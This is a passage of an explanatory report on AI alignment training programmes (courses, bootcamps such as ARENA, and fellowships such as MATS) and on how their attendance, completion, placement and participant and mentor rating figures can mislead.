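# What self-study, courses, bootcamps and fellowships have produced for alignment research

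## The routes into alignment research and how their results are measured

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Few people learn to do it through ordinary degrees, because computer science courses mostly teach students to build models, and few university departments have anyone who could supervise a thesis on aligning them.

Many sources use the wider label "AI safety", which also covers the security of AI systems, their misuse and much policy work. So a programme that reports how many of its alumni work in AI safety is probably counting some people who do no alignment research.

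Many newcomers have entered alignment research through short programmes outside universities or by teaching themselves. People in the field call the sequence of self-study, courses, bootcamps and fellowships the pipeline, although many people skip parts of it.

### Six ways in

A course is a part-time programme of weekly readings and group discussion, usually online. A reading group is the informal version, often run by a student club. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours, either five hours a day for six days or five hours a week for six weeks. For each session, participants read and write for two or three hours, then join about eight others on a two-hour video call with someone who knows the field. The course is free, and the six-week version can be done alongside a job. The readings survey the main lines of work. Participants don't do research during the course, but graduates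 can apply for a separate project sprint to do some.

Bootcamps are full-time, last one to five weeks and teach technical skills through exercises. The best-known is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. *ARENA 9.0 Call for Applicants* (2026) offered about 30 places in London from 5 October to 6 November 2026, with the first week optional. Participants mostly program in pairs. They build a small language model and learn mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. They then study reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and tests of what models can do, and spend the last week on a small research project. Applicants must code well in Python and pass a coding test and an interview. ARENA pays for travel, visas, housing and food but gives no stipend, so participants forgo about a month's wages.

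AI Safety Camp puts volunteers into project teams. Its 2026 edition, described in *AI Safety Camp 11*, ran online from January to April, and each team worked on a project that its leader had proposed and the organisers had selected. One team set out to start a YouTube channel of short videos about losing control of AI. Another planned to have AI agents search for recurring circuits inside language models. According to *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*, leaders must give at least ten hours a week, and a year of a PhD or one earlier camp is enough experience to lead a research project, so a team may have nobody senior in it. Pay depends on donations. In an appeal for the 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp said it could run 25 projects with $40,000 but would need $300,000 to pay stipends of $1,500 to leaders and $1,000 to team members. Even then, it would pay only those who said the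 money would help their work.

A fellowship here is a programme of about three to six months, usually paid, in which a newcomer does research under a mentor. MATS (the letters now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is the standard example. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* (2026) describes a 12-week programme in Berkeley or London that pays $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel, with a budget for computing. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* puts the commitment at 40 hours a week. Each fellow joins a stream, a group working on the research agenda of one mentor or mentoring team. Fellows can apply to stay on for another 6 to 12 months, and more than 80% of those who apply succeed, so a 12-week fellowship often lasts about nine months or longer. SPAR, a lighter programme, also pairs newcomers with working researchers for three months, but remotely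 and for 5 to 20 hours a week.

AI companies now run their own fellowships. Anthropic takes fellows for four months and does not require a PhD or earlier publications. Its researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and shape the work with their mentors. Anthropic advertises a stipend of $3,850 a week, or roughly $16,700 a month. This is more than two and a half times what MATS pays, though MATS also provides housing and food. Fellows must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and Anthropic does not sponsor visas. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, with a stipend, computing and mentors. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset, and gives fellows no access to its internal systems.

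Anyone can study independently without being admitted to a program. A learner can work through the AI Safety Atlas, a free online textbook, or the exercises from ARENA, which runs a chat group for people studying alone. Learners need time and money to live on, and a few funders will cover living expenses. Independent study is the hardest of the six routes to measure because nobody keeps a list of the people who tried it, so nobody knows how many gave up.

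*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) places the routes into alignment research on a grid with four stages of readiness: self-study and weekend hackathons, then BlueDot's courses, then ARENA, SPAR and AI Safety Camp, and finally MATS and the company fellowships. The author made the grid with an AI model's help and calls the placements "somewhat vibes based". One commenter thought it "wild" to put SPAR and AI Safety Camp in the same box as ERA, a full-time fellowship.

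### From a hostel in 2018 to more than twenty fellowships

In November 2017 Linda Linsefors went to a conference in London to look for people to do AI safety research with. She left with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite others, which led to a written proposal. *AI Safety Research Camp* presented the camp as a way for people to find out whether research suited them without the time and lost income of a master's degree or a PhD. The camp's organisers did not see it as a full replacement for either.

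The organisers of AI Safety Camp had booked a 12-person apartment in Gran Canaria for a small trial in April 2018, but more than 30 people applied, so they took over a whole hostel instead. Five teams worked there for ten days, without teachers, on topics they had chosen themselves. In an account she co-wrote the following month, Linsefors said one reason for this design was that few experts had time to train anybody, so the camp was meant to use as little of their time as possible. Even so, many senior researchers were slow to answer when the organisers emailed for advice. AI Safety Camp later reported that the trial cost €11,572, or €579 for each of 20 participants. The camp moved online in 2020 and has stayed mostly online since. For the early 2025 edition, 418 people applied to join a team.

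Organised courses on alignment appeared around 2021. One of them, AGI Safety Fundamentals, had run several rounds before its team took the name BlueDot Impact. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* describes the February to April 2023 round as eight weeks of reading and small-group discussion followed by a four-week project, at about four hours a week. MATS took its first cohort in the winter of 2021–22 and built its programme around mentors, which AI Safety Camp had tried to do without. Anthropic's fellowship began in early 2025. In 2026 MATS added an autumn round, which brought it to three cohorts a year, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

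By spring 2026 there were more than 20 research fellowships, and people who run such programmes estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish one that year. The estimate is rough and probably counts people who complete two fellowships in 2026 twice, but it is still far larger than any earlier figure. MATS, for example, had 631 alumni after nearly five years. BlueDot Impact estimates that only a few thousand people, broadly counted, are working "to make AI go well", so employers may not have room for all the fellows.

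Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* gives a range of 1% to 5% for programmes of its kind and about 3% for Pivotal itself, a research fellowship in London. The rate at MATS was a little higher for the summer 2026 cohort. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers, or 5.7%, for about 120 places. A language model first screened out applications that clearly fell short, which left 1,991. Automated scoring then cut these to the 804 who could apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and the 63 who were ranked but got no offer went on a waiting list.

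People apply to several fellowships at once, so even if each accepts only 3% of its applicants, more than 3% of would-be fellows may find a place somewhere. The rates also depend on which applicants are counted. The same MATS round accepted 5.7% of everyone who applied and 16% of the 804 applicants whom mentors could consider.

### One career, counted three times

Ruth, a hypothetical software engineer, reads about alignment on her own for a few months and then takes a six-week online course in the spring. In the autumn she goes to a bootcamp. The following summer she spends three months in a fellowship, where she and three other fellows write a paper with their mentor. By Christmas a safety organisation has hired her.

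Ruth finished everything she started, so she adds one to the completion figures of three programmes. Her effect on their completion rates depends on which group the rate is based on. If 100 people applied to her course, the organisers admitted 40, 30 came to the first meeting and 24 stayed to the end, the completion rate could correctly be given as 24% of applicants, 60% of those admitted or 80% of those who came to the first meeting. Sources can disagree on the counts even for small groups. Linsefors gave 32 applications and 25 acceptances for the first AI Safety Camp, while the camp's later log lists 31 and 27.

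The placement rate is the share of a programme's alumni who work in the field at a given date. If someone completes a course, a bootcamp and a fellowship before being hired, all three programmes can truthfully report the placement, so adding their totals counts one researcher three times. Real programmes do share alumni. BlueDot Impact's course page names both ARENA and MATS among the places its alumni have gone, and ARENA's call for applicants lists alumni who became MATS scholars first among its successes.

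Programmes also define a placement differently. BlueDot Impact's headline figure counts graduates who "land impactful roles" within six months of a course. MATS covers everyone who graduated before 2026 and reports whether they work in AI safety or security now. Ruth took her job more than a year after her course, so a six-month rule would leave her out of the course's figure, though her employer could still appear on its list. Programmes often learn about jobs from surveys, so their figures also depend on the share of recipients who respond. Alumni who moved into other work may be less likely to reply.

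It is easy to check whether a paper exists, but programmes count publications differently. Ruth's paper has four fellows as authors. A programme that counts papers, as MATS does, would record one. Anthropic reports the share of fellows who have published work from their fellowship, so the same paper would count as four successes. If one of the four had also been attached to a second programme, both programmes could list the paper. Publications are a poor measure of the course and the bootcamp, because neither aims to produce papers.

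None of this shows what difference the programmes made in Ruth's case. That depends on what would have happened to her, and to the job she got, without them. She was already reading on her own, so she might have reached the same point a year later anyway. The employer might also have hired somebody just as good, in which case the programmes changed Ruth's career a great deal but had little effect on the field's output.

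Counterfactual effects are harder to add up than placements, because their total can be higher or lower than the number of people the programmes brought into the field. Suppose Ruth needed the course to get into the bootcamp, the bootcamp to get into the fellowship, and the fellowship to get her job. The staff of each programme can truthfully say that she would not be in the field without them, so the three programmes together claim three careers for one person. Now suppose she was determined enough that any one of the programmes would have sufficed. Removing a single programme would change nothing, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero, even though removing all three might have kept her out. A funder who divides a programme's budget by its "counterfactual hires" can therefore get a cost per hire that is too low or too high.

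Good outcomes can also reflect whom a programme admitted rather than what it did for them, which is known as a selection effect. The 126 people a fellowship picks out of 2,203 should do well later even if it teaches them nothing. A comparison group of similar people who did not take part, with their outcomes measured in the same way, would help separate the two effects. The obvious candidates are applicants who fell just below a programme's admission threshold. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes them as people who "would actually have been a good fit" had there been room, but programmes seldom publish what became of them.

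## Attendance and completion records

At the start of 2023, BlueDot Impact was not tracking attendance and had only patchy reports from participants, although attendance is about the easiest outcome to measure. During that year it built its own video-call system, which logs who joins each session, so its later figures are much more reliable than the early ones it compares them with.

### BlueDot's alignment course

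EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, ran a forerunner of BlueDot's course in the summer of 2021. Groups of about five met online once a week for seven weeks. The organisers accepted 168 of 258 applicants, and about 120 of them (71%) came to at least three-quarters of the discussions. Some groups thrived, while a few dwindled to nothing. The organisers planned to train facilitators better, match group members more carefully and make it easier to switch groups for a week.

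By 2024 the course had a learning phase of weekly discussions, followed by a project phase with about 20 hours of independent work. For the March 2024 round, Jones's (2024) *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* reports that attendance fell from 74% of participants at the last learning session to 54% at the first project session and 39% at the last project session, and that 36% submitted a project.

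*AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reported that 50% of participants submitted a project, up from 36% in March 2024 and 17% in February 2023. Judges rated 56% of the June submissions high quality, compared with 42% in March. So 28% of all June participants produced a high-quality project, up from 15% in March. Jones does not give the number of participants behind these percentages.

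Jones puts attendance at the session 8 discussions at 67%, down from 71% in March. The March figure seems inconsistent with the earlier retrospective, which reported 54% for session 8, then the first project session. The 71% probably refers to the end of the learning phase, when attendance was 74% according to the earlier retrospective. Jones suspects that attendance fell because a new session made the course a week longer. But in March attendance dropped by only one percentage point between sessions 6 and 7, so one more week of ordinary attrition would explain only part of the fall.

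BlueDot changed the project phase in several ways at once. In June it kept participants in their existing groups for projects, whereas in March it had regrouped them so that people doing similar work could help one another. Staff also gave them templates for the proposal and write-up, had them set goals and report on progress, required more feedback between participants, and showed them good projects from the previous round. Jones thinks these changes may have reduced the drop-off but is "uncertain what exactly did this".

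BlueDot's data can't separate the effects of the changes, because everyone in the June round got all of them and no group kept the old format. The participants may also have differed, since BlueDot had recruited with a completely new set of advertisements. Of the changes, keeping groups together has the best independent support. Several facilitators told BlueDot that reshuffling had been a mistake, and one said the new groups were much less engaged and lost far more people. BlueDot's governance course kept its groups together that spring, and Jones reports that a first analysis suggested this helped people continue into the project phase.

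The rise in quality is weaker evidence than the rise in submissions. For the June round, BlueDot advertised for project judges and hired them after a short work test. It had previously used its own staff, some facilitators and people it knew. The new judges may have marked more generously. BlueDot had also told participants earlier and more clearly what the judges would look for, which may have improved the projects themselves.

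The 2023 figures are even less reliable. According to BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024), projects in that round focused more on career planning, while later participants were expected to do research. The figure rose from 17% to 36%, but the two percentages are for different tasks. BlueDot's 44% figure for attendance at the last learning session in 2023 is only a best estimate.

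Jones also compares the March 2024 round with other kinds of teaching. Eight-week online courses usually have completion rates of 2% to 15%, and attendance at university tutorials is roughly 30% to 60%. The comparison with online courses is too favorable to BlueDot, because BlueDot had screened its applicants and put them in small groups with a facilitator. Tutorials are a fairer comparison, and 74% at the end of the learning phase is still good by that standard.

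### Thirty completions, out of how many?

AI Safety Collab is an eight-week introductory course that local groups run together, with an optional project afterwards. Its German organisers published fuller counts than BlueDot did. In winter 2023, AIS Collab Germany had 118 applicants and confirmed places for more than 95% of them, but only 63 attended at least once. Weekly attendance fell from about 90% at the start to about 40% by week 8. The organisers counted 30 "successful" completions, half on the alignment track and half on the governance track, and received fewer than five projects.

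Those 30 completions are 48% of the people who attended at least once but only 25% of the applicants. The first rate measures how well the sessions retained people who had tried one. The second also counts people who applied but never attended. They were nearly half of the applicants, and few of them had been turned away.

The summer 2024 round had 83 applicants. Sixty people attended at least once, 38 completed the round (63% of attenders, or 46% of applicants), and there were two projects. The following year, when ENAIS, the European network behind AI Safety Collab, invited local groups to join, it advertised a "63% completion rate" from previous rounds. *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer Local Organizer Sign-ups Open* (ENAIS, 2025) does not give the calculation, but the figure matches 38 out of 60. The rate for the two rounds combined was 55% of attenders, or 34% of applicants.

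The requirements for completing the course are also unclear. If the weekly percentages refer to people who attended at least once, about 25 people came in the last week of the winter round and about 29 in that of the summer round. Both numbers are smaller than the number of completions, so some people must have completed the course without attending the final session.

The programme grew quickly after that. In spring 2025 it had 372 applicants, of whom 312 were accepted and 236 were assigned to groups. AIS Collab Germany left the entries for attendance, completions and projects blank, to be filled in when the round ended. It also changed its definition of an active participant from someone who had attended a session to someone with a place in a group. It reported that the share of accepted people who became active rose from 73% to 76% in 2025, but because the definition changed, the two figures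 aren't comparable.

University groups rarely seem to publish completion figures. Students at Georgia Tech run one of the better-documented groups. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, by Khire, yix and colleagues, gives as its headline result for the year that at least 15 members were placed in AI safety roles, but this figure doesn't show how many people began. An informal reading group may have no list of members to count from. Before the 2021 course, Cambridge had a discussion group that anyone could join. EA Cambridge recalls that keen newcomers came, lacked the background to follow, and left, but nobody recorded how many.

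There don't seem to be public completion rates for self-paced versions of these courses either. No figures comparable with those for 2024 appear to be public for BlueDot Impact's 2025 and 2026 rounds, which is more surprising because BlueDot has a system to log attendance. It now advertises more than 10,000 alumni. Newer completion figures would be interesting because people can now take some of its courses in a single intensive week, which leaves much less time to drop out.

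### A deposit and a stipend

Two programmes used money to keep participants from dropping out. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) took a deposit from participants in Sydney and Melbourne. It ran for 14 weeks from March to May 2025 and was meant for people who could not leave a job, a degree or a family to attend a bootcamp abroad. Participants met every Saturday from 9:30 to 5:00 for an hour's lecture, then programmed in pairs, with a different partner each week. They worked through parts of the ARENA bootcamp's curriculum, covering about one bootcamp day's material each week, and spent the last three weeks on a project. They also studied for an average of nearly three and a half hours a week outside the Saturday sessions.

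TARA received 46 applications and enrolled 21 people without interviews, and 19 of them finished. Each participant paid a bond of A$150. Those who came to at least 10 of the 14 Saturdays and completed a project got A$165 back. The programme cost A$18,880, or just under A$1,000 for each person who finished, though volunteers did much of the organising and companies lent the rooms.

The 19 finishers put their chance of getting through ARENA's curriculum alone at 41.8% on average, and nine of them put it at 30% or lower. These are guesses by people who had just succeeded in a group and liked it, so they are weak evidence about self-study. Similarly, one participant in ARENA's 2026 bootcamp told the organisers that its main benefit was structure and motivation, more than faster learning.

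Nobody can say how much the bond contributed to the completion rate, because every participant paid it. A$150 is a small loss compared with 14 Saturdays. The bond may have worked mostly by deterring unsure applicants, in which case it raised the completion rate by changing who enrolled.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, ran ML Safety Scholars online in the summer of 2022, mainly for undergraduates. Students were asked to spend 30 to 40 hours a week studying machine learning, deep learning and then safety. The stipend was $4,500, or $4,000 for students who skipped the optional final project. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports more than 450 applications and just over 100 admissions. Of the students admitted, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out.

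About 61% of students completed the programme, which paid them and had rejected more than three-quarters of its applicants. Many students had ticked a box confirming they had 30 to 40 hours a week available, then assumed the figure was exaggerated. Students could give more than one reason for leaving. Thirteen cited personal, family or health problems, 12 wanted to spend the time on something else, and eight found the material harder or slower than they had expected.

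Eight of the 41 had plagiarised. Woodside suspected 19 students in all, including at least two who seemed to have enrolled for the stipend with no interest in the content. Most of the others had probably just fallen behind. Woodside found more copying among struggling students, wrote that "when students feel backed into a corner, they will cheat," and regretted being slow to grant extensions.

Women were much more likely to drop out than men, with an odds ratio of 5.5 (80% confidence interval 2.6 to 12). The size of the gap is uncertain, and staff had to guess the gender of some students. Women more often cited personal, family or health reasons, and staff caught a larger share of them plagiarising. Woodside thought earlier offers of help and extensions would have kept more of them.

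Students originally had to pass every assignment to graduate. During the summer, Woodside began letting them skip two, and estimates that about six of the 63 would not have graduated in time otherwise.

TARA, which took a deposit from participants, had a much higher completion rate than the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Scholars, which paid them a stipend, but the two programmes differed in nearly every other way. TARA participants met in person one day a week and did some reading in the evenings, while ML Safety Scholars participants studied full-time for a summer, alone at a computer.

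### Full-time bootcamps

A full-time schedule doesn't by itself make people drop out. Over four rounds of the ARENA bootcamp, 111 people started and 110 seem to have finished. The spring 2025 round had 28 participants at the start and 28 in its survey on the last day, with average daily attendance of 96%. The September 2025 and January 2026 rounds also seem to have kept all their participants, 27 and 29 respectively. The eighth bootcamp, which began in London in May 2026, had 27 participants, and 26 finished.

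These participants had already cleared the obstacles that thin out an online course: they had got through ARENA's selection and arranged a month or more away from their ordinary lives. Most of the losses came before the first day. Across the same four rounds ARENA selected 137 people, and 26 of them, or 19%, did not come. Three deferred to a later round, one took a job, and the rest were unable to attend. (For the 2026 summer round ARENA gives both 30 offers and 35 people selected. Only the second number fits with the eight who could not come and the 27 who did.)

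A programme's other results can exclude people who dropped out. In the 2026 summer report, the bootcamp's average ratings cover the 26 people who finished and exclude the one who left, which makes little difference. The omission matters much more for ML Safety Scholars, where two-fifths of the students had left and only graduates answered the final survey. Fellowship results could have the same problem. MATS counts the careers of people who graduated, so its placement rate might exclude anyone who left midway.

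The table compares the programmes that published head counts. For the first two, the starters column gives the number admitted, because neither programme reported how many people attended at least once.

| Programme | Applied | Started | Finished | Share of applicants | Share of starters | Rule for finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Cambridge's course, summer 2021 | 258 | 168 | about 120 | 47% | 71% | Three-quarters of discussions |
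| ML Safety Scholars, summer 2022 | over 450 | about 104 | 63 | under 14% | 61% | All but two assignments |
| AI Safety Collab, winter 2023 | 118 | 63 | 30 | 25% | 48% | Not stated |
| AI Safety Collab, summer 2024 | 83 | 60 | 38 | 46% | 63% | Not stated |
| TARA, spring 2025 | 46 | 21 | 19 | 41% | 90% | 10 of 14 Saturdays and a project |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | 571 | 27 | 26 | 5% | 96% | Staying to the end |

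AI Safety Collab's summer round had about ten times ARENA's completion rate as a share of applicants, but a far lower rate as a share of those who started. The rate per applicant mostly reflects how many people a programme turns away, so it is useless for comparing a selective bootcamp with an open course. It is more useful to an organiser who accepts nearly everyone and wants to know how many places to offer.

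### Finishing a course and doing research later

Completion is some evidence that the format suited the participants, but much weaker evidence that they can do research. The closest thing to a test of research ability in these records is BlueDot's project, but 20 hours is a short time in which to show much, and some participants and a facilitator thought it was too little for anything substantive. Jones judged that the June 2024 round had improved participants' research taste (the ability to tell a good research idea from a bad one), but for most of them only from "poor" to "okay".

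Missing sessions also doesn't reliably show that someone has given up. Jones calls attendance a proxy, especially in the project phase, when some people skipped group sessions to work on their own or meet their facilitator one to one. Some people leave for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as a sick parent, and those who leave after deciding that research is not for them may have got what they needed from the course.

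Finishing a course also doesn't mean that a person intends to go further. About a quarter of the respondents to AI Safety Collab's surveys planned to pursue a career related to AI safety, but only about 18 of 63 participants responded in the winter round and eight of 60 in the summer. TARA reported more definite steps soon after its course ended. One participant had accepted an offer from a research programme, three others had found part-time AI safety roles through their projects, and one was turning a project into a paper on removing a language model's knowledge of bioweapons. That is encouraging for a group of 19, though most had nothing comparable to report yet.

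ML Safety Scholars provides rare evidence on whether finishing one programme predicts success in the next. Among its graduates, 29% had already completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group. Woodside found no significant relationship between this experience and students' grades or their chance of dropping out. The same was true of earlier courses in machine learning and advanced mathematics. The analysis covered only about 100 students, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and it didn't follow them beyond the end of that summer.

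## Ratings by participants, mentors and selectors

Organisers mostly rely on ratings out of ten to judge what people learned, because attendance records show only who stayed to the end of a programme. Participants rate the teaching and their own skills, and fellowship mentors rate the fellows. The ratings are easy to collect, and most people answer because the organisers ask them while they are still in the building.

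### ARENA's surveys

ARENA has probably published the longest series of such ratings. It surveys participants when the bootcamp starts and again on the last day. Since spring 2025, both surveys have asked participants to rate their skills from 1 (a complete beginner) to 10 (a complete expert). The table shows the average ratings for the last five rounds, with arrows from the first survey to the second. "Evaluations" means designing tests of what language models can do. The last column shows participants' confidence that AI safety is the right field for them.

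| Round | People | Enjoyment | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Right field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 33 | 9.1 | – | – | – | 7.7 → 8.2 |
| Spring 2025 | 28 | 9.3 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.9 → 7.5 | 7.9 → 8.4 |
| September 2025 | 27 | 8.9 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 7.7 → 8.4 |
| January 2026 | 29 | 9.7 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 8.3 → 8.7 |
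| Summer 2026 | 26 | 8.8 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 7.4 → 8.7 |

ARENA gives two different sets of starting scores for September 2025. One set exactly matches the spring 2025 scores, so it is probably left over from the earlier report. ARENA later misquoted that round's enjoyment score as 8.7.

Earlier rounds are harder to compare. The 2023 bootcamp lasted six weeks, and about 16 people answered each question in its exit survey. O'Rourke and McDougall reported in *ARENA 2.0* that 14 strongly agreed that they had gained practical skills they would need in their ideal job, but only five strongly agreed that they were more confident of being a good fit for the field. The early 2024 round had just 11 participants, according to ARENA.

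Since spring 2025, average self-ratings have risen by about three points in each subject, but ARENA seems to have published no test scores to compare them with. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted to measure learning "through methods other than self-reporting" and proposed judging the final projects on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and engineering practice. Three years later, ARENA still drew most of its findings from the two surveys.

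Self-rated gains can be too small or too large because people's idea of an expert changes as they learn. Someone who rates their interpretability skills at 5 on the first day may later realize that 2 would have been more accurate. If they rate themselves at 6 on the last day, the survey records a gain of one point instead of four. Some September 2025 participants told ARENA that the surveys had missed part of their progress for this reason.

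In the next two rounds, ARENA asked participants how accurate their first ratings were in hindsight. In January 2026, roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In the summer, most thought their ratings had been about right, two thought they had been too high, and a larger minority thought they had been too low. First ratings that were too low would make the measured gains too big.

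ARENA also interprets the scores inconsistently. The January 2026 participants rated themselves higher in reinforcement learning and evaluations than earlier groups had, which ARENA took as consistent with its impression that the cohort was unusually strong. The summer 2026 participants rated themselves lower at the start, although they came from ARENA's largest pool of applicants and 12 of the 26 had a PhD or were working towards one. ARENA suggested that academics from other fields were more aware of what they had yet to learn, rather than concluding that the cohort was weaker. That is plausible, but if strong participants may rate themselves either high or low, there is little point in comparing cohorts by their average ratings.

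The gains look larger when participants rate their confidence in a specific task. In summer 2026, average confidence in building one standard type of reinforcement-learning agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9, a bigger rise than for reinforcement learning in general. People can probably judge a specific task more accurately than a whole subject, but these participants had done the exercises only two weeks earlier, with teaching assistants on call, and may not have been able to repeat them alone. Confidence in identifying circuits inside a language model rose from 4.3 to 7.9, even though some participants said that they and others had got through only about half of that week's material.

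People may also be able to make large gains without the bootcamp. In all four rounds with before-and-after scores, self-ratings rose most in evaluations. Yet the summer 2026 participants thought they could have learned the evaluations week's material on their own in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning. Only one of the 26 chose evaluations as their favourite part of the course. Their estimates for the four taught weeks add up to 9.6 weeks of self-study, though these estimates are weak evidence for the same reason as the TARA finishers' guesses.

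Enjoyment depends on many things besides learning. Enjoyment ratings fell from 9.7 in January 2026 to 8.8 in the summer, while self-rated gains stayed about the same. The summer participants slept in rooms without air conditioning during London heatwaves and had a 40-minute commute, and four found the office too crowded to concentrate. In a group of 26, five unhappy people could account for the whole drop.

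Ratings are more useful for comparing parts of one course, because the same people score them all under similar conditions. In 2023, participants gave the interpretability chapter a median of 9 for structure, but only 5 to a chapter on training large models across many processors. The organisers had tested the second chapter less, and decided to break it up and move the most important parts elsewhere. When ARENA introduced the evaluations week in September 2024, 12 of the 33 participants filled in a separate form and rated their enjoyment at 4.9 out of 7. Their most common complaint was about bugs in the code.

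### Plans on the last day

At the end of ARENA's summer 2026 bootcamp, six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months. All six had their offers before the bootcamp began, so it did not get them hired, though it may have prepared them for the work. Six others were in hiring processes, eight were applying, five planned to apply, and one was heading for a neighbouring field. ARENA credits itself with starting two of the hiring processes and calls these "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither person had yet been hired.

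The pattern was similar in earlier rounds. In spring 2025 eight of the 28 had offers, though ARENA noted that most of the eight already had them at the start. Another 19 were applying or planning to apply. In September 2024 four of the 33 had jobs and 24 were applying or planning to. Saying that you plan to apply takes no effort, and ARENA selects people partly for how likely they are to work in AI safety, so the high numbers may mostly be a selection effect.

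Average confidence that AI safety is the right field rose in all five rounds, by between 0.4 and 1.3 points. ARENA counts this as a success, but says a fall in someone's confidence is equally useful because the person has learned that the work may not suit them. Each view is reasonable, but together they mean that neither a rise nor a fall could count against the bootcamp. A reader of the September 2024 report doubted that five weeks with all expenses paid was a cheap way to find out whether the work suits someone, compared with a hackathon.

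Organisers sometimes get unwelcome results from exit surveys. In 2023 some participants left the bootcamp more interested in governance than when they arrived, although it was meant to produce technical researchers. O'Rourke and McDougall responded by considering governance reading groups and speakers.

### How mentors rate their fellows

A mentor's rating ought to be better evidence than a self-rating, because the mentor has watched the fellow work for two or three months and may have other newcomers to compare them with. In summer 2023, 60 scholars (as MATS then called its fellows) worked with 15 mentors. MATS asked the mentors how strongly they supported each scholar continuing their research. A 10 meant the mentor would be very disappointed if the research stopped, and a 5 meant the mentor was undecided. The average was 8.1, and MATS highlighted that 94% of scholars received a 7 or higher.

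A reader objected that people usually treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores, so the result was closer to "6% of scholars failed" than to 94% succeeding. MATS replied that 28% had received a 9 and 18% a 10, and pointed to the definitions on the form. The reader thought people inflate their scores regardless of the definitions. A mentor then said they had given "a bunch of 7s and 8s for people I'm excited about" and felt bad about going higher unless the case was obvious.

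A 7 could be lukewarm from one mentor and enthusiastic from another. The 46% of scholars with a 9 or 10 is more informative than the 94%, though it leaves out good scholars whose mentors rarely gave high marks. Not every mentor answered. Mentors may also have had a reason to be generous, because MATS relied heavily on their endorsements when deciding which scholars could stay on for the extension. MATS accepted 25 of the 33 who applied.

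The following winter, MATS asked mentors about more concrete achievements. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that mentors evaluated 56 of the 63 scholars. They thought that 77% could produce a first-author paper at a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a new research organisation. These judgments are better than marks out of ten because somebody could check them a few years later, though only partly, since a scholar who never publishes might still have been capable of it.

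Mentors that winter also rated scholars' commitment to reducing the risks from AI, and the median was 8. This did not reassure one commenter, because many of the mentors worked at or with the large AI companies, and the commenter worried that scholars wanted to join those companies for prestige. When MATS split the scores, mentors at the companies had given their scholars 7.3 on average and the others had given 8.0. MATS thought company mentors were probably stricter and also had some less committed scholars. The commenter found the second explanation much more likely. The averages can't show who was right, because each group of mentors rated different scholars.

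Scholars also rated their own understanding of the main alignment organisations' research agendas. In summer 2023, these ratings rose by an average of 1.75 points on a ten-point scale, but two people's fell by a point. MATS suggested that the two had answered inconsistently or had realised how little they knew at the start. Another scholar commented that they might really have understood less by the end, as the fellowship had led this scholar to concentrate on a few areas and read less widely. A lower score on this question therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the fellowship went badly.

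Satisfaction scores at MATS are so high that they have little room to rise. On average, scholars rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 8.9 out of 10 in summer 2023 and 9.2 the following winter. When advertising its summer 2026 round, MATS reported an average rating of 9.4 for its previous programme, with a median of 10.

MATS asked scholars at the start and end of the summer 2023 research phase what stood between them and a successful career in alignment research. Most obstacles were named by fewer scholars at the end. At the start, 70% felt unconfident about writing a grant proposal, and by the end 80% felt confident. But more scholars named their publication record and their software engineering experience at the end, and publication record had become the main obstacle. MATS suggested that some scholars had underestimated these obstacles at first, or had switched to careers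 with different requirements.

In the winter round, the biggest improvements were in finding mentors and collaborators, gaining experience with a particular agenda and writing grant proposals. Funding became a more common obstacle, and at the end over 60% of scholars named their publication record as one. Two or three months is seldom long enough to publish anything, and MATS expected most scholars to write their first papers during the extension, so the publication figure doesn't mean the fellowship was failing.

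### Do the selectors pick the people whom mentors rate highly?

After its summer 2023 round, MATS concluded that it had admitted some scholars who were unlikely to do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and that better applications would have let it identify them. For the next round, it paid the programming-test company CodeSignal to screen some applicants. Rocket and colleagues report that 40% of admitted scholars had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. One mentor rejected an applicant with a perfect score and later wished that their applicants had more programming experience.

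An analysis dated 10 May 2026 examines whether such screening works. The website that carries it (MATS, 2026) names no author, but somebody at MATS or working for it presumably produced the analysis, because it uses anonymised MATS records and makes recommendations for the autumn 2026 round. Its technical notes suggest that an AI coding tool did much of the work. MATS does not seem to have published its own account of the findings. The text contradicts the tables in several places, and the tables are safer to rely on.

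MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) reports that the coding test predicted admission with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78 in three successive cohorts. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Among admitted applicants, test scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in those ratings the coding test and other application features together explained, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026).

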